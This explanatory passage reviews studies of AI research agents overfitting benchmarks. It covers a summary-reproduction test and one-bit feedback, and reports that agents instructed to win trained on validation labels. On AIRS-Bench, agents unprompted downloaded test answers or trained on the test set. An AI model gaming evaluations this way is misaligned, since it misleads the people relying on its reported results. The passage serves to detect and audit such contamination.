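The MLE-bench studies mostly measure how unreliable scores mislead a search. Bertran and colleagues asked how much an agent overfits when the scores are reliable. Arora and Zhang had imagined an expert who rebuilds a model from a short description. Bertran and colleagues could use an agent as that expert because an agent starts each new session with no memory of the last one.

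The study used eight datasets, covering tables, images, text and other data. For CIFAR-10, it split the official test images at random into 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for a holdout set that no agent could access. Three agents, all versions of Claude Opus, had different jobs.

1. The explorer searched for a good model using full validation scores. Each new best score was a checkpoint.
2. The compressor read the explorer's records and wrote a summary of the strategy behind each checkpoint, in at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or pieces of words).
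3. The reproducer received the summary and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. It wrote a training script from the summary and trained a model, without any tuning.

The explorer could pass on what it had learned about the validation images only through the summary. One CIFAR-10 summary simply listed a small VGG-style network, its layer sizes, the learning rate and a few other settings.

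With a 32-token summary, the reproducer matched the explorer on 38 of the 41 checkpoints, including 7 of 8 on CIFAR-10 and 5 of 7 on ImageNet. The results with 64 tokens were the same. On a language-modelling task, an explorer's strategy with about 30 unusual choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but performance dropped sharply at 8. Reproducers with an empty summary only reached the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did carry information.

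The standard for a match was loose, however. A reproducer passed if its validation score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms, so if the explorer had 94% accuracy, a reproducer with 89.3% would pass. Most studies of CIFAR-10 have found overfitting of a few tenths of a point, which this test would miss. Better evidence comes from the holdout set, where the explorers' scores stayed close to their validation scores on all eight datasets.

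The mathematical guarantee from short summaries is also weak. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token messages that the union bound allows an error of up to 19 points on 5,000 validation images. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while the summaries use a small set of machine-learning terms.

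### One bit of feedback per model

In a second experiment, the explorer learned after each submission only whether the model had beaten the best so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder works the same way but also releases scores. The search stopped after 50 submissions or seven improvements, whichever came first.

This makes the possible histories easy to count. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the history up to the j-th improvement depends only on which of the other 49 submissions were the remaining j − 1 improvements. There are C(49, j − 1) ways to choose them. With the 5% risk of failure divided equally among the seven improvements, the margin of error for the j-th is

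ε = √(ln(2 × C(49, j − 1) × 7 / 0.05) / (2n)).

For n = 5,000, the margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh, which could have arisen in about 14 million ways. Counting full scores the same way gives a margin of about 20 points, because each of the first 49 scores could take any of 5,001 values. The final CIFAR-10 model had a validation accuracy of 93.9%, and a sharper inequality narrows the range for it to between 2.5 points below that score and 2.0 points above. The guarantee holds only if the researchers fix both limits before the search starts.

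Explorers with one-bit feedback did at least as well on the holdout data as those with full scores, on all eight datasets. Their validation and holdout scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points on the five classification datasets. The researchers infer that the agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, with effects large enough to detect from a yes-or-no answer. This may not hold when there is less room for improvement. Each training run was limited to 5 to 10 minutes, and the final CIFAR-10 accuracy of about 94% is well below the 98% that the best networks reached in the studies by Recht and colleagues. When the remaining gains are a tenth of a point each, many apparent improvements will be luck, and an agent that sees only one bit can't tell a tiny gain from a large one.

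### Agents told to win at all costs

Bertran and colleagues also checked whether the reproduction test would fail when explorers overfit the validation set. They told explorers that their only goal was to maximise validation accuracy and gave them the validation examples with their labels. For some datasets they also made overfitting easier. The CIFAR-10 version, for example, had only 200 validation images, and 10% of the labels in the training and validation sets were wrong.

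The agents trained on the validation data, by fine-tuning their models on it or mixing it into the training set. At 38 of the 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score, which the researchers counted as overfitting.

| Checkpoints | Reproducer failed to match | Reproducer matched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Not overfitted | 6 | 58 | 64 |

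The reproducers, who had summaries of up to 128 tokens, failed on every overfitted checkpoint and on 6 of the other 64. The test was therefore very good at detecting cheating, but the agents had trained on the answers, which is far cruder than gradually adapting to a few hundred scores. The threshold for overfitting was also high. At a validation accuracy of 94%, a checkpoint counted as overfitted only if its holdout accuracy was below 85.5%. The researchers say they did not try to imitate subtler kinds of overfitting, so the perfect detection rate doesn't apply to those.

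### Answers from the web and from pretraining

Agents can also find the test answers without any feedback from a score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system on the 20 research tasks in AIRS-Bench, and it beat the best published result on 11. They then read the code of all the solutions and found problems in five of those 11.

| Task | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports | Downloaded the dataset's public files and looked up the test answers, for a perfect score |
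| Working out what a pronoun refers to | Trained on a public validation set that AIRS-Bench uses as its test set |
| Writing code | Used a language model that had probably seen the problems in training |
| Two tasks on comparing sentences | Used models already trained on a very similar task |

The agents took these shortcuts without being told to cheat. A hidden validation set doesn't protect against them, since a model that has learned the test answers does well on any hidden part of the same public data. Most of the six clean successes came from tasks such as predicting molecular properties, where the agents trained models from scratch. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that people need to audit agents' results, because it's impossible to tell a better method from contaminated data by the scores alone.

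The same concern applies to what the agent's language model has memorized. Winning solutions to many Kaggle competitions are public, so a longer search on MLE-bench may give the model more chances to recall one. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, a model that had memorized the validation labels could bypass both the short summary and the one-bit feedback. They barred agents from using pretrained networks on ImageNet for a similar reason. They also argue that with memorized labels, an agent wouldn't need many rounds to improve and a reproducer wouldn't need a summary.

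This makes memorised labels unlikely, but memorised recipes are harder to rule out. Thousands of papers have refined training recipes for CIFAR-10 using the official 10,000 test images, and a language model learns those recipes in pretraining. The validation and holdout sets in this experiment are two halves of those images. If a standard recipe slightly overfits them, it will raise the scores on both halves, so comparing the two will show no gap. Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on data collected after the language model's training ended.
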